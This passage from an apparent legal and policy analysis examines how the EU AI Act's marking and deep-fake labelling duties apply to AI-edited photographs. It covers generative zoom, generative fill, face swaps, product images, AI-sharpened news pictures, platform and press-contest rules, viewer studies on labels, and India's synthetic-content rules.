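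Google's generative zoom is harder to exempt, because rebuilding an image with new pixels from a generative model is close to what the definition of standard editing rules out. Android Authority calls the result "an effectively generated picture based on a real scene". Google could reply that filling in pixels for clarity is on the exempt list, and that an enlarged picture of a brick wall still shows a brick wall. That may be right for the wall, but it is wrong for the sign with new words and probably for the jet with the loose engine. Since the phone cannot reliably tell these results apart and the model runs only at long zoom, it makes sense to mark every picture in which the model ran.

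The compliance deadline also depends on the launch date. The Pixel 10 Pro was on sale before August 2026, so Google had until 2 December to comply for that phone. Google unveiled the Pixel 11 Pro ten days after Article 50 took effect. If the marking duty covers the 120x zoom, the new phone had to comply from its first day on sale, unless an authority regards the zoom as the same system Google had already sold in 2025.

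### Does anyone have to label it?

The labelling duty does not apply to private users. For a newspaper, a company or a professional photographer, the duty depends on whether the picture is a deep fake.

An ordinary moon shot that illustrates a calendar or an article about the tides probably isn't a deep fake. The Commission accepts that AI changes to insignificant aspects of a picture may have little effect on how viewers judge it, and craters that everyone knows are there are a good example. The uncertainty comes from the word "or" in the definition. Under a strict reading, a truthful picture that only seems authentic is still a deep fake, and a regulator could apply that reading to the moon shot. This is unlikely for everyday uses because the Commission insists on judging the picture as a whole, including its context and audience.

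A news site probably needs to label an enhanced picture if it publishes the picture as a record of something unusual on the moon, or of how the evening sky looked, because this invites readers to rely on what the software changed. A professional who publishes a photograph of a screen as the real moon probably needs to label it too, since it is neither authentic nor truthful. The deployer's good faith makes no difference, because the Commission's test does not require an intention to deceive.

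The hardest case is an advertisement in which a phone maker presents a moon shot as proof of its zoom. PetaPixel argued that such marketing suggests the phone's optics can capture detail that they cannot. The maker could deny that the picture is false, since it shows the moon correctly and is a real sample of the phone's output. But viewers who take it as evidence of what the lens can do are misled about the feature being advertised. The Commission counts an AI-generated product image as a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product's characteristics. This image shows the moon rather than the phone, but the same reasoning applies, and a careful advertiser would add a label.

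## Generative fill and object removal

With generative fill, a person selects a region of a picture, often types what should appear there and picks a result, whereas with AI zoom the phone's software determines what to add. Using generative fill does not by itself determine whether a picture needs a mark, because people use the same tool for edits that look like clear manipulation and for covering a speck of dust.

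### How a model fills a gap

The user selects the region to replace, called the mask. The software discards that part of the photograph, and a generative model, usually a diffusion model, fills it with new content. As Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*, developers train diffusion models to remove random noise added to pictures, so that the models can later turn pure noise into a picture step by step.

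A fill also has to match the rest of the photograph. One method uses an ordinary diffusion model and, after every step, overwrites the area outside the mask with the original photograph, with noise added to match that step, so the new content forms next to the real surroundings. Developers can also train a model specifically for filling by hiding random areas of the training pictures and giving the model the mask and the visible remainder as extra inputs. Such a model usually continues lines, shadows and textures more smoothly across the edge.

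If the user types a description, it steers each step towards that content. Without one, the model tends to continue the surroundings, so the same tool can also remove objects. The starting noise is random, so each run gives a different result, and editing programs typically offer several to choose from. People tend to choose the most convincing one, which may not be the closest to what was there.

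Finally, the program blends the new content in. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture, and decompressing it changes every pixel slightly. A well-designed program therefore keeps the original pixels outside the mask and uses the model's output only inside it, with a soft transition at the edge. Some assistants that edit pictures from typed requests redraw the whole photograph instead, so a face or a street sign far from the edit may also change.

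When the program keeps the original pixels, it can identify exactly which part of the picture is invented. For camera pictures, Punnappurath and colleagues had to estimate this by comparing two versions.

### Copying from the same picture

Retouchers removed objects long before generative models existed. The clone tool copies pixels from a spot the user chooses, and healing tools copy the texture but adjust its colour and brightness to match the new location. Content-aware fill, which Adobe added to Photoshop in 2010, finds the source automatically. For each small patch of the gap, it searches the rest of the photograph for a patch that matches the surroundings, copies it, and repeats the search until neighbouring patches fit together.

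Copying usually works as well as generating for removing a wire against the sky, but copying fails when the photograph doesn't contain what the gap needs. If a lamp post hides half of a face, a copying tool can cover the post only with pieces of the visible picture, while a generative model can draw the missing half. But copying tools can also falsify a scene. An editor can make a thinly attended rally look full by copying people from one part of the crowd to another.

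Content-aware fill of this kind follows a search procedure written by people and learns nothing from data, so it is not an AI system in the European Commission's reading. The definition of a deep fake also covers only AI content. A newspaper that uses the clone tool to make a rally look bigger therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label the picture, although it deceives its readers just as much as one that uses a generative model.

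One reason for the difference is that generative tools let people with no retouching skill make many convincing fakes quickly, and the European Commission counts manipulation at scale among the risks that the duties should reduce. This reason applies well to an invented person but poorly to an erased wire, because both kinds of tool can remove a wire in seconds. A program may also offer both methods behind one button, so users may not know whether AI removed the wire.

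### Five edits to one photograph

Suppose someone photographs a house from across the street and makes five edits to the picture with generative fill. The maker of the program has to mark the result of each edit unless that edit counts as standard editing or an insubstantial alteration. Anyone who publishes a result professionally has to label it if it is a deep fake.

A photographer uses generative fill to remove a dark spot that sensor dust left in the sky. The Commission's guidelines list the removal of such spots as exempt. The exemption applies even though a generative model painted the replacement sky, so the picture needs neither a mark nor a label.

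A power cable crosses the view in front of the house. The guidelines don't mention cables, so the general entry on objects applies, and removing the cable requires a mark only if that changes the picture's meaning and substance. It hardly does in the owner's album, but it does in an estate agent's advertisement, because a buyer would want to know about the cable. The agent probably also has to add a label, since the European Commission treats an advertising image as a deep fake if it misleads people by making the product look more appealing than it is.

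Whether removing a passer-by from a photograph triggers the duty to mark it or the separate duty to label it as a deep fake depends on context. The guidelines' list of edits that require marking includes removing people, if it changes the picture's meaning and substance. Their passage on deep fakes gives "removing passerby" as an example of an edit that may be too insignificant to make a picture a deep fake. Removing a stranger who is walking past the gate in the agent's advertisement triggers neither duty. But if the house belongs to an official under investigation and the passer-by is a businessman accused of bribing him, a newspaper that removes the man has falsified the story. The program's maker would have to mark that picture, and the newspaper would have to label it. The European Commission warns specifically about substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images.

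The maker cannot tell these pictures apart. But the program has the original photograph and the mask, so it could check whether the selected region contained a person and mark every picture from which a user removed one. This would mark many harmless holiday photographs, but not pictures from which a user removed only dust or cables.

To turn an owner's 4:3 photo into a 16:9 picture, the model extends the background at both sides. Filling in pixels to change the aspect ratio is on the exempt list, as long as the edit is non-substantive. In advertisements, the European Commission expects background extensions to have only a minor effect on how people judge the product, and it accepts a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape. This reasoning suits cars better than houses, because a house's buyer also gets its surroundings. If the model draws a hedge where there is a petrol station, the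 extension changes what the advertisement conveys, and the picture should carry both a mark and a label.

If a user asks for a woman to be added on the front step, the result is not standard editing, which excludes new content. Inserting people is also on the list of edits that require marking. The tool's maker could only argue that a tiny figure in the distance does not alter the picture substantially, which is hard to maintain when she is on the front step. It doesn't matter for the label that the woman doesn't exist, because the European Commission considers it enough that a depicted person could plausibly exist.

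The amount of generated material is a poor guide to whether a picture needs a mark. A generated figure 400 pixels tall and 130 wide needs one, though it covers less than half a percent of a 12-megapixel photograph. The generated strips at the sides of the widened picture usually don't, though they make up a quarter of it.

### How platforms drew the line

Social media platforms faced the same problem before Article 50 applied, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has changed its answer several times. In May 2024 it began labeling posts "Made with AI". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study submitted by Meta, reports that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. Photographers objected that a lightly retouched photograph was not made with AI. The label appeared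 on such photographs because editing programs write a signal into the file when someone uses an AI tool, and Meta's systems reacted to that signal regardless of how much the tool had changed.

Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", which was no longer false for retouched photographs but gave viewers less information. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only modified, and kept it visible for content that AI had generated. This settled the photographers' complaint, but a real photograph with an AI-generated person added also counts as modified, so its label moved into the menu just as it did for a photograph with dust removed from the sky.

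Meta still described this arrangement on its help page in the spring of 2026, when it required users to label only photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, not still images. On 2 December 2026 it extended the requirement to realistic AI-generated images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that obviously unreal content and minimally edited images remain exempt. When Meta detects an unlabelled post that needs a label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. It will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly fail to label. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, says this puts more of the responsibility on creators.

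The new rule covers a fully generated photograph of a house but exempts a house photograph with the dust removed. The house photograph with the invented woman falls between "AI-generated" and "minimally edited", so creators will have to guess how Meta classifies it. For advertisements, Meta treats generating a background with its own AI tools as a material edit that calls for an AI info label, while the European Commission regards replacing a background for aesthetic reasons as usually minor.

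YouTube's test is closer to the Commission's. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose when they use AI to meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content, for instance by altering footage of a real event or place. It exempts minor edits that are primarily aesthetic and could not mislead viewers "about what actually happened". Its examples include sharpening, upscaling, repair, background blur and extending a backdrop to simulate a moving car.

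YouTube's exemptions from disclosure include beauty filters, although the European Commission requires a mark for substantial changes to a face. They also include the use of generative AI to make a thumbnail, the still picture that persuades people to click on the video. An invented scene that would need a label inside the video can therefore appear in the thumbnail without one.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced in May 2026 that the label for photorealistic, meaningfully altered content would move to a prominent place, directly below long videos and on top of short ones. For slightly altered content, the disclosure stays in the expanded description. YouTube also began to apply labels itself when it detects significant photorealistic AI use. Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk having their content removed or losing their place in the programme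 that pays them. Unlike Meta, YouTube does not describe reduced reach as a penalty.

Most platforms have not got as far as a definition. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these, 27 described how they govern AI-generated content and 18 had rules on disclosing or labelling it, but only nine defined it or a related term. The definitions they found also differ widely:

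- TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio "generated or modified by deep- or machine-learning processes". All five edits to the house would count, and so would the denoised night shot.
- Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, counts a work only if "all or most of the production process is carried out by AI". None of the five edits would count, not even the added woman.
- Patreon, where fans pay creators, defines deepfakes as manipulated or digitally altered works that misrepresent people or places or show something that never happened. The added woman would count, and because the wording does not mention AI, so would a rally filled out with the clone tool.

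Patreon's wording is the closest to what viewers care about but the hardest for software to apply. The survey covers only what platforms published, and Gao and colleagues caution that practice can differ.

LeeYouk (2026) interviewed two creators and four viewers in preparation for *Unspectacular Feed*. One creator, who made finance and economics posts for Instagram, used generative fill to adapt magazine images to the layout and did not disclose it. The creator considered the edits minor and feared that people would assume AI had made all of a labelled post and scroll past it. After discussing possible misuse, the creator had doubts about exempting routine edits from disclosure.

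LeeYouk then built a prototype feed in which creators outline the generated region and state why they used AI, and viewers can blur that region. Fifteen creators tested it and reported that they could describe their production choices precisely. Fifteen viewers in a parallel test became more aware of partial edits, but they did not always trust a picture even when they approved of its disclosure. Such a system would tell viewers that only the edges of a magazine picture were generated, which a label for the whole post cannot do. But it depends on creators being honest unless the editing program supplies the mask.

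### The rules of a press-photo contest

World Press Photo, which runs a yearly contest for photojournalists and documentary photographers, has had to decide which edits leave a photograph fit to serve as evidence. For the 2026 contest, its *What counts as manipulation* prohibits adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects within the frame, except by cropping or by removing sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. The prohibition covers clone tools and painting as well as AI. Photographers may not copy material at the border to make a neat crop possible, or remove a shadow or a mark on someone's skin.

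World Press Photo automatically disqualifies images that use generative fill or are fully generated. It accepts other AI tools as long as they do not significantly change the image as a whole, "introduce new information to the image" or remove information that the camera captured. Photographers may use denoising, for example, to a limited extent, which the organisers and the jury determine. World Press Photo bans all AI enlarging tools, including Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, on the grounds that they use generative models to add information.

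| Edit | EU duty to mark | World Press Photo, 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensor dust | Exempt | Allowed |
| Removing a power line or passer-by | Mark if meaning and substance change | Prohibited |
| Widening the background | Exempt if nothing substantive is added | Prohibited |
| Adding a person | Mark | Prohibited |
| Blurring the background with a phone's portrait mode | Exempt | Prohibited |
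| Neural denoising | Exempt if meaning and substance stay the same | Allowed within limits |
| AI enlargement | Not named; exempt at most if it only adds clarity | Prohibited |

In 2023 World Press Photo briefly planned to admit AI-generated images to its Open Format category, but reversed the decision after several days of criticism. It cited its "long-standing values of accuracy and trustworthiness" in *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*. The contest's code of ethics, in *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*, also requires photographers to be open about the entire process of making a picture. The ban on generative images continues in the 2027 contest, which opened on 1 December 2026, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

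For objects and people, World Press Photo's rule is much easier to apply than the Commission's, because the organisers exclude an entry if someone has removed a passer-by, without having to decide whether he mattered. Where significance does matter, as with strong changes of colour or contrast, a jury decides. World Press Photo also has evidence that authorities and viewers normally lack, because photographers whose entries reach the final stages must hand over the files as recorded by the camera or be eliminated.

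The rule on enlargement is harder to defend in principle. Suspicion is reasonable, because doubling a picture's width and height leaves three out of four pixels without a measurement of their own. But a denoiser trained for realism can also add false bricks to a dark wall, while an enlargement network trained only to minimize error may add very little. World Press Photo's condition about new information would separate these cases, but the organization's examples sort them by type of tool.

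Phones are a harder case. Under the 2026 rules, smartphone pictures qualify only if the photographer used the standard shooting mode, without HDR, portrait mode, creative lighting effects or panorama. Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* objects that "a fair bit of ordinary, honest photography" falls outside these limits. The rule may also exclude too little, because many phones merge several frames even in standard mode. A moon photo taken in standard mode would satisfy the rule on modes even if the phone had added craters, which are new information. Comparing the photo with the camera's file would not reveal them, because they are already in that file.

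A contest can set strict rules because photographers enter voluntarily and know that their pictures have to serve as records. If the same rules decided which images must be marked, they would cover millions of holiday pictures from which someone had removed a lamp post. They could still help authorities assess news photographs, because the European Commission refers to sectoral practices when it defines standard editing, and to standard editorial practices when it discusses journalistic images. If press photographers regard removing a passer-by as manipulation, a newspaper will struggle to present it as routine editing. These professional standards help to decide when the newspaper must add a label, but not when the maker of the editing program must add a mark.

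## When an altered photograph counts as a deep fake

A professional who publishes a photograph altered with AI has to label it only if it is a deep fake. The definition of a deep fake in Article 3(60) of the AI Act depends on whether the picture would mislead viewers, whereas the duty to mark depends mainly on what the software did to the picture. The definition covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Paragraph 113 of the European Commission's July guidelines divides this definition into four criteria, all of which a picture must meet. An altered photograph meets three of them almost automatically.

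### Resemblance, existence and subject

Recital 134 adds that the content must "appreciably" resemble its subject. The Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing distinctive features. This requirement can matter for a generated face that vaguely resembles an actor, but it hardly matters for an edited photograph, because most of the image still shows the subject as the camera recorded it.

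The Commission treats anything that could plausibly exist or have existed as "existing", although the word seems to limit the definition to real people and things. It excludes only unrealistic subjects with no potential to mislead, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), concluded from the May draft that a realistic picture of an invented person is a deep fake even if it resembles nobody in particular. This leaves "existing" with little meaning, and a court could read the word more literally. A literal reading would rarely change the outcome for edited photographs, because the street or house in the picture exists.

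The Commission also reads the list of subjects broadly. "Entities" are animals and other living things, "persons" include people's expressions and behaviour, and "events" are realistic scenes or situations. The "events" category matters most for photographs, because a picture can show a false event even if everyone in it is real. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is an AI-manipulated image of two real footballers in front of a building that resembles a stadium.

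### What viewers would wrongly believe

The remaining criterion, false appearance, decides nearly every case. A picture can give a false impression of how it was made (authenticity) or of what it shows (truthfulness), and the moon shot did only one of these. Under paragraph 114, the deployer has to judge the picture as a whole, including its message, where it appears, who will see it and what they expect. A photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deep fake, but realism alone does not decide the question. The test is objective, so an honest mistake is no defence.

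A picture can also fall outside the definition because of what its audience expects. Cinema audiences do not expect backgrounds and special effects to be real, so AI-generated scenery in a feature film is unlikely to be a deep fake. An AI-generated actor probably is a deep fake, as is an untruthful AI-generated scene in a documentary.

The definition requires only that the picture would mislead "a person". Meding and Sorge noted that this might include pictures that fool a child but not an adult, and that it was unclear what knowledge to assume. Paragraph 115 rejects the "average" person standard that the Commission uses to decide whether a chatbot is obviously AI. Deployers must consider children, elderly people and others with little knowledge of AI if they are likely to see the picture, and misleading that part of the audience may be enough. But deployers do not have to anticipate that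 strangers will spread the picture further. A retouched picture that needs a label on a newspaper's public page may therefore need none in a newsletter for professional photographers.

The allowance for insignificant changes in paragraph 116 may cover lighting adjustments, colour correction, noise reduction and cosmetic enhancements, so the denoised night shot is normally not a deep fake. But none of these edits is exempt in every context. If a newspaper illustrates a crime report with a photo in which denoising software has generated a false plate number, the photo needs a label.

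Deployers must disclose deep fakes even in artistic, satirical and fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the work's nature is evident to the audience. Where a picture both informs and entertains, the Commission applies the ordinary labelling rules.

### A smile from another frame

Google's Best Take, the feature used to make the face-swapped group photo, is a hard case for the criterion of false appearance because every face it uses is real. According to Meding and Sorge, the frames it combines can be up to ten seconds apart.

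The argument for calling the result a deep fake is that it shows a situation that never occurred. A swap is most useful when no single frame shows everyone smiling with open eyes, since the software could otherwise choose a frame that does. Suppose a phone takes ten frames of six people, and each person looks good in 60% of the frames, independently of the others. All six look good in a given frame with a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, so the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten frames is about 38%. Each person almost certainly looks good in some frame, so in the other 62% of cases the phone can build a group photo that matches none of the moments it recorded.

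Panoramas and high-dynamic-range pictures also combine frames taken at different moments, as Meding and Sorge noted about standard editing, and people do not usually object to them. A panorama of a street may show a pedestrian at one end who had left before the camera reached the other. If combining moments made a picture false, every night shot built from a burst of frames would be suspect.

The comparison is weaker for faces. When a phone merges exposures to improve brightness, the software tries to avoid problems caused by movement between frames. Best Take combines frames because people's expressions changed between them. Viewers of a panorama mostly want to know what a place looks like, but a group photo also shows them how people behaved together.

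Meding and Sorge accept that an average viewer would probably still call the picture authentic, since the inserted smile existed within seconds of the rest of the scene. But they point out that ten seconds is enough for a mood to change. A person may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke about them, and the swapped picture would show that person joining in. They conclude that such a group photo "may well constitute a deep fake", but they don't conclude that every face swap does. They also think the definition leaves authorities and courts enough room to decide individual cases sensibly.

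The Commission's later guidelines support this conclusion, because their examples of authenticity include people's actual behaviour and the accurate course of an event. They also suggest a distinction between replacing closed eyes and replacing an expression. Opening someone's eyes is close to a cosmetic adjustment, because a blink doesn't indicate mood, whereas replacing a scowl with a smile changes what the picture conveys about the person.

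Whether an altered photograph counts as a deep fake also depends on context. A wedding photographer who corrects a blink in a posed portrait probably does not need a label, since guests pose for such pictures and the couple want everyone to look their best. A newspaper that edits a smile onto a minister's face after failed negotiations has published a deep fake, even if the minister did smile eight seconds earlier. The maker's duty does not depend on context, because the Commission lists face replacement among the edits that need a mark. The wedding portrait may therefore carry a hidden mark but no visible label.

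### Product photographs

A product photograph should be compared with the product itself, because buyers want to know what they will receive. In the Commission's view, rearranging existing products, rescaling an image or correcting its colour usually has only a minor effect on how people judge the product.

An edit can make a picture more accurate. If a shop's lighting gives a white shoe a yellow tint, AI colour correction makes the photograph match the shoe more closely. Removing a speck of lint from the picture doesn't change how the product itself is shown. But if the software also makes coarse leather look smooth, it alters a characteristic of the product, and the advertisement needs a label. The July text lists "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the possible minor edits, but a seller can't rely on those words if the adjustment hides a real flaw.

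The Commission gives an image that makes a product look more appealing than it is as an example of a deep fake. This leaves advertisers little room to argue that everybody expects products to look better in advertisements, although paragraph 114 gives that argument some support by making audience expectations relevant. The Commission also treats the criterion as separate from deception under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. A picture can therefore be a deep fake without breaking that directive, and labelling a misleading advertisement does not make it legal.

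As with the clone tool, the definition does not cover a food stylist brushing oil on a burger before the photograph, although consumer law still applies.

### News and police pictures sharpened by AI

People who sharpen a blurred news picture usually want to see what happened more clearly, but the software may invent the detail they are looking for.

On 11 September 2025, the day after the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in Utah, the FBI released two grainy photographs of a person of interest. People tried to improve them with AI tools. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reports that xAI's chatbot Grok replaced the US flag and apparent eagle on the man's shirt with a white patch containing random shapes, and distorted his sunglasses. When another user asked for better quality, Grok produced an image of a man who looked like the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

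The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the altered pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect", although it carried a Grok watermark. The office later edited the post to say the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. Fox 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* called the altered pictures "fake photos, not 'enhanced' photos". Lead Stories' *FBI did not release high resolution video of shooting suspect* (2025) describes a sharp video that circulated with a call for tips to the FBI. The person who posted it admitted making it with generative AI, which had added several false elements.

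Similar errors followed two fatal shootings by federal immigration agents in Minneapolis in January 2026. After the first, people used AI to remove an agent's mask, and the software had to invent the face beneath it. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that people then accused Steve Grove, a Missouri gun shop owner who said he had never been to Minnesota. An expert quoted in CP24's *AI enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026) saw the case as an example of what happens when people mistake AI hallucinations for evidence.

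The second victim was Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse whom agents killed on 24 January. Someone sharpened a still from a blurry video of the shooting. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the sharpened image was missing an agent's head and hands and that a leg had blended into a gun on the ground. Thompson's *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (2026) observed that such flaws looked crisp where the original was blurry. Briceño's *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (2026) traced an altered image to Google's Gemini. Users had shared it as proof that Pretti was holding a gun, but he was holding a phone.

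Senator Dick Durbin's office also showed the picture on the US Senate floor and expressed regret for the mistake, according to an agency report carried by Channels TV (2026). His spokesperson said that staff had not realised the image had been "slightly edited". That may fairly describe how much the picture changed, but it does not help anyone who needs to know what the agents and Pretti were holding.

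Under the Commission's test, sharpened pictures like these are deep fakes when publishers present them as records of what happened. They resemble real people and a real event, and viewers rely on them for details that the software invented. The allowance for noise reduction does not apply, because it covers only changes that hardly affect viewers' judgement. It also makes little difference if an invented face happens to be accurate, because the picture is still not authentic when publishers present it as a camera's record.

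It is harder to say who would have to label such pictures. If the Utah case had happened in the EU, the private person who used Grok would not be a deployer. The police force would not be one either if it had only passed on someone else's picture, as a hosting platform does. That would leave only xAI's duty to mark the picture, and in the actual case the sheriff's office overlooked even a visible watermark.

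A police force that sharpens a suspect's picture itself is a deployer, and it has to label the result if it is a deep fake, unless a law authorises this use for investigating crime. A newspaper that sharpens a still from a video has the same duty, but the exception for investigating crime does not apply to it. A sensible newsroom would publish the blurred original beside the sharpened version, or leave the sharpened one out.

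It is less clear whether cosmetic changes to news portraits count as deep fakes. *MS NOW shared AI-manipulated Alex Pretti photo on TV, website and YouTube* (2026) reports on an altered portrait that, according to social media users, made Pretti look more attractive. The alteration doesn't change the facts of the shooting, but a news portrait shows viewers what a person looked like, so a change to the face may matter more there than in a family album.

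Fact-checkers also disagree about what to call such pictures. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) argued that a video shared as "AI-enhanced" should be called "AI-generated", because the software had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026), a paper on image forensics, objects to a single "fake" label because that label confuses how someone processed a picture with whether the picture is accurate. It distinguishes camera images from retouched, locally tampered and fully synthetic ones. A retouched picture can be accurate, so viewers cannot tell from its category whether to believe it.

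### How viewers read the labels

Viewers disagree about which edits need a label. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held five online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. A few thought minor edits such as filters didn't need a label, because people have used them for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because it is hard to tell when a subtle change alters the meaning. Some suggested separate wording, such as "edited with AI", but one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

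The wording of a label does affect trust. *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026) tested the labels "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced" on news content with 415 people. Participants found content labelled AI-generated the least credible and content labelled AI-influenced the most credible. The experiment did not test photographs, so it is only indirect evidence for them, but it gives some support to creators who fear that a general AI label makes a light edit look like a fabrication.

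A more detailed label may reduce this problem. In an online experiment, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared labels with basic, moderate and maximum detail on AI-generated images. Participants found the more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and did not engage less with the posts. They were more sceptical of images about high-stakes subjects.

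Viewers also take a label as a judgment of whether a picture is true. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, in random order. Six contained genuine news photographs and six contained pictures that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event shown had really happened.

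On a scale from 0 to 1, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in pictures by 0.091 and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.093. Both effects are just under 0.3 standard deviations and statistically indistinguishable. Participants apparently took a statement about how a picture was made as a warning. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with an earlier American experiment, in which "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Article 50(4) uses both "generated" and "manipulated". A publisher who correctly labels an edited photograph "manipulated" may therefore raise more doubt than one who labels a wholly invented picture "generated".

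Among people who had seen labels, belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as a label reduced belief in the picture it was attached to. If the same increase applied to unlabelled AI pictures, labelling fewer than about one in six AI pictures would increase total belief in them.

However, the rise was clear only for genuine photographs, at 0.024, where more trust is welcome. For unlabelled AI pictures it was 0.011, which could be due to chance. The labelling rate in practice also seems to be higher than one in six. An audit of four platforms, which LeeYouk cites, found platform labels on 33% of the deep fakes that experts had identified. Sharpened photographs may be labelled less often, since many people who post them do not think of them as AI content.

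The larger experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues varied the origin of a picture separately from the truth of the claim beside it. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the EU and the United States each judged 24 posts. Half of the claims were false, and half of the images were AI-generated rather than human-made. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

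Labels helped participants a little with false claims beside AI images, which they judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But in the groups that saw labels, people believed true claims beside AI images less often, and false claims beside human-made images more often. Overall, they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, even though disclosure rules are meant to protect viewers.

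*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same pattern in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels lowered belief in political posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true, and partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* reports a Dutch experiment with 1,018 people that compared AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and notes written by other users. The three did not differ significantly overall in how well they reduced belief in false pictures, but users' notes worked best for pictures about immigration.

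These results support labeling fewer harmless edits, because a label on a lightly corrected portrait misleads viewers if they read every AI label as a warning. They also support labeling sharpened police pictures reliably, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign that the picture is genuine.

### False pictures made with any tool

Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act covers some of the pictures that Article 50(4) of the AI Act misses. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and describes prominent markings for generated or manipulated images, audio and video that appreciably resemble existing subjects and falsely appear authentic or truthful. Its wording nearly matches the AI Act's definition of a deep fake but does not mention AI.

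The provision therefore covers a rally photograph on such a platform if an editor filled out the crowd with a conventional clone tool. It also covers a picture there that a private person sharpened with Grok, since the provision applies regardless of who made the picture. But a newspaper's own website is not a very large platform, so neither law would require a label on the clone-tool picture there.

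The Digital Services Act is also less strict. The Commission describes marking deep fakes under Article 35(1)(k) as one of the measures that platforms may adopt to reduce systemic risks, such as disinformation that threatens elections, whereas Meding and Sorge describe the article as an existing obligation to label them. On the Commission's reading, a platform can choose other measures if they deal with the risk, and a single misleading photograph may not amount to a systemic risk.

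The same article provides for an easy way for users to declare such content. A deployer can meet the AI Act's disclosure duty for content posted on a platform by using that platform's labelling tool, provided the label clearly discloses the AI origin. According to Greenberg Traurig, labels that a platform adds automatically do not relieve the deployer of that duty.

Platforms will also find it harder to detect manipulation done with conventional tools, because Article 50(2) does not require software without AI to mark its output. Neither law requires a label on an unaltered photograph with a false caption. But in an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, viewers were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images when other posts carried AI labels.

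## Definitions in laws outside the EU

India's rules on synthetic pictures, like Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, apply whether or not AI was used. They cover anything that passes for real and was made or altered with a computer. China, California and South Korea instead base their definitions on the technology. Phone makers and software companies sell much the same products in all these places, so one photograph can fall under several definitions.

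### India

India regulates synthetic content through its IT Rules of 2021, which bind intermediaries (companies that store, transmit or otherwise handle other people's content). In October 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published a draft amendment on "synthetically generated information". The draft defined this as information artificially or algorithmically created, modified or altered with a computer in a way that makes it reasonably appear authentic or true.

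Almost every digital photograph fits that definition, because phones correct colours algorithmically and the result looks authentic. Tattle (2025), an Indian group that builds tools against misinformation, objected that it would cover changes to contrast or brightness and filters on uploaded pictures. The draft also required a label covering 10% of the content, even if the owner had only brightened the picture. On a 12-megapixel photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the label would be a strip 300 pixels high along one edge. WITNESS (2025) warned that the draft would stigmatise journalists and artists who use AI to edit, caption or translate, and that cautious platforms might take their work down.

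The ministry greatly narrowed the text. The final rules date from 10 February 2026 and have applied since 20 February, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). The official correction of 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), changed references to criminal statutes but did not change the definition. According to *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the new wording requires content to be audio or visual, appear real, and portray an "individual or event" in a way that people are likely to perceive as indistinguishable from a real person or real-world event.

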